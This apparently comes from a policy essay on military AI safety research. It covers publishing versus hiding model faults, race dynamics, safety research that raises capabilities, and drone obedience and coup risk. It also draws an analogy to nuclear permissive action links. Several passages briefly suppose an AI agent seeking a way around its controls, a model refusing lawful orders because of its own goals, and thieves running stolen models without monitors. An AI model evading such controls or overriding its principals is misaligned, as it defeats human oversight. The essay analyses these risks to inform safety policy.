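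DARPA's record on AI is better, since many of its programmes published their tools. But those programmes mostly studied models that anyone could obtain. Faults in a model on a classified network are much harder to publish, because describing how the model fails also shows others how to make it fail. Agencies could still publish the method for finding such faults and keep the faults themselves secret. Even then, companies would have to choose to use the method. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (the probability of an AI catastrophe), a forum post, argues that financial incentives may lead reckless developers to reject even convincing safety research.

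Secrecy about *capabilities* can also lead a state to overestimate its rival. Such a state may put too much into capability and too little into safety, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) explain in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Fear of a German bomb helped drive the Manhattan Project, although Germany turned out to be far behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

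Openness doesn't always make a race safer, however. A state that learns it is hopelessly behind may give up, which lowers the risk, but one that learns it is only slightly behind may take more risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the most reckless racer is a bitter rival who is behind but can still win. People seem to act similarly, since the players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) turned to unsafe development when they were losing. So methods for preventing accidents are the safest things to publish, and the case for revealing who is ahead is much less clear.

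### Safety research that makes models more capable

Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to get AI to do what people want. It also made chatbots useful enough to sell, and the money paid for larger models. Military research could have the same effect. Suppose a DARPA team teaches planning agents to recognise when a task is beyond their ability and ask a person. The agents would make fewer disastrous mistakes, and officers would give them harder work.

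*Against racing to AGI* uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that helps to sort good projects from bad ones. The model compares the capability frontier (how powerful the best systems are) with the safety range (how powerful a system developers can handle safely). Suppose the frontier is at 10 and the safety range is at 7. A project that raises the safety range by two and the frontier by one narrows the gap from three to two. If it instead raises the frontier by two and the safety range by one, the gap widens to four, even though developers now know more about safety.

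Nobody can measure how much an advance adds to a system's capabilities or to people's ability to handle frontier models, but comparing the two is still useful. A tool that detects whether a model is hiding something helps people handle the model and adds little to what it can do. Better performance in fog makes a drone much more capable but does almost nothing to help people handle a frontier model.

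One advantage of capability benefits is that companies adopt methods that make their products better. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses the term "safety tax" for the extra cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one. If a method makes a model both safer and more useful, the tax is zero or negative, and the method will spread without regulation. A tool that only improves safety spreads slowly because it adds costs without increasing sales. The research that reaches developers most easily is therefore also the most likely to speed up their progress. A funder who wants to lower the total risk will often have to pay for less popular research and then find a way to get companies to use it.

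### Obedience to whoever is in command

A weapon that obeys every order is as dangerous as the person giving the orders. People who try to seize power by force normally need many soldiers to go along, and soldiers sometimes refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin and his supporters were holding out, and the coup collapsed within days.

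Suppose a plot needs ten units to obey, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Real units watch one another, so the true figure could be quite different, but their obedience is still far from certain. If drones that always follow orders replaced the soldiers, the chance would be 100%. Steerability research that succeeded in making drones this obedient would lower the risk that machines act on their own goals, but raise the risk that a few people use them against everyone else.

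Keeping the machines unreliable would not solve the problem, because random failures, unlike refusals based on conscience, would hinder a lawful commander as often as a plotter. Designers could instead make some orders impossible for one person to give. For example, armed drones might operate inside the country only after two separate offices had each entered a code, and the system could automatically send a record to Congress and the courts. This safeguard would not require the machine to judge whether an order was lawful, but it would fail if the plotters controlled both offices or the engineers who maintain the system.

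Developers could also train models to refuse plainly illegal orders, as the law requires of soldiers. This protects against a wider range of plots, but it conflicts with corrigibility, since a model that may refuse orders on legal grounds may also refuse lawful ones because it has misread the law or has a goal of its own. After Anthropic's exclusion, suppliers have little commercial reason to try it.

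### The locks on nuclear weapons

Governments have dealt with a similar mixture of motives before. In the 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He wanted to be sure they could act if they lost contact with Washington. Stafford and colleagues recount that he knew this made an unintended nuclear war more likely. The United States was also placing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, often under light guard.

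Kennedy stopped sending more of these nuclear weapons until there were plans to fit them with permissive action links, according to the National Security Archive. These locks prevent anyone from detonating a weapon without a code from higher authority. Officials wanted to prevent an ally from seizing a weapon and to prevent "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". The Joint Chiefs of Staff were unenthusiastic because they doubted that any device could increase both safety and readiness. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962) committed the government to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons under NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them. It also stated that the Atomic Energy Commission would need extra money for the work. The 2026 order to give priority to research on reliable AI includes no similar statement about funding.

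The locks were an impure public good. The United States paid for them to keep control of its own weapons, but they also made everyone a nuclear war could have harmed a little safer. American officials let the Soviet Union know about the locks because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. The Soviets built locks of their own, though it is hard to say how much the American example influenced them.

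The locks also made it easier to resume sending weapons to Europe. By the late 1960s the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons there, roughly twice as many as when Kennedy took office. Under the break-even rule, the locks and other safeguards had to cut each weapon's chance of unauthorised use by more than half to leave Europe safer. They probably did, because the weapons had previously had little protection against a determined thief.

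The comparison with AI is weakest for misalignment. A lock only controls who can use a weapon. A bomb has no goals and will never look for a way around its lock, but a capable AI agent might. Engineers could also specify exactly what a lock had to do and then hire people to attack it, which they cannot yet do for a model's goals. In a coup, whoever holds the codes could use the weapons despite the locks.

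Another difference is that governments owned every nuclear weapon and could recall all of them for modification, while private companies own most frontier models and the Pentagon is one customer among many. If a government adds a good monitor to its own copy of a model, the other copies are no safer, and a thief who steals the model can run it on rented servers without the monitor.
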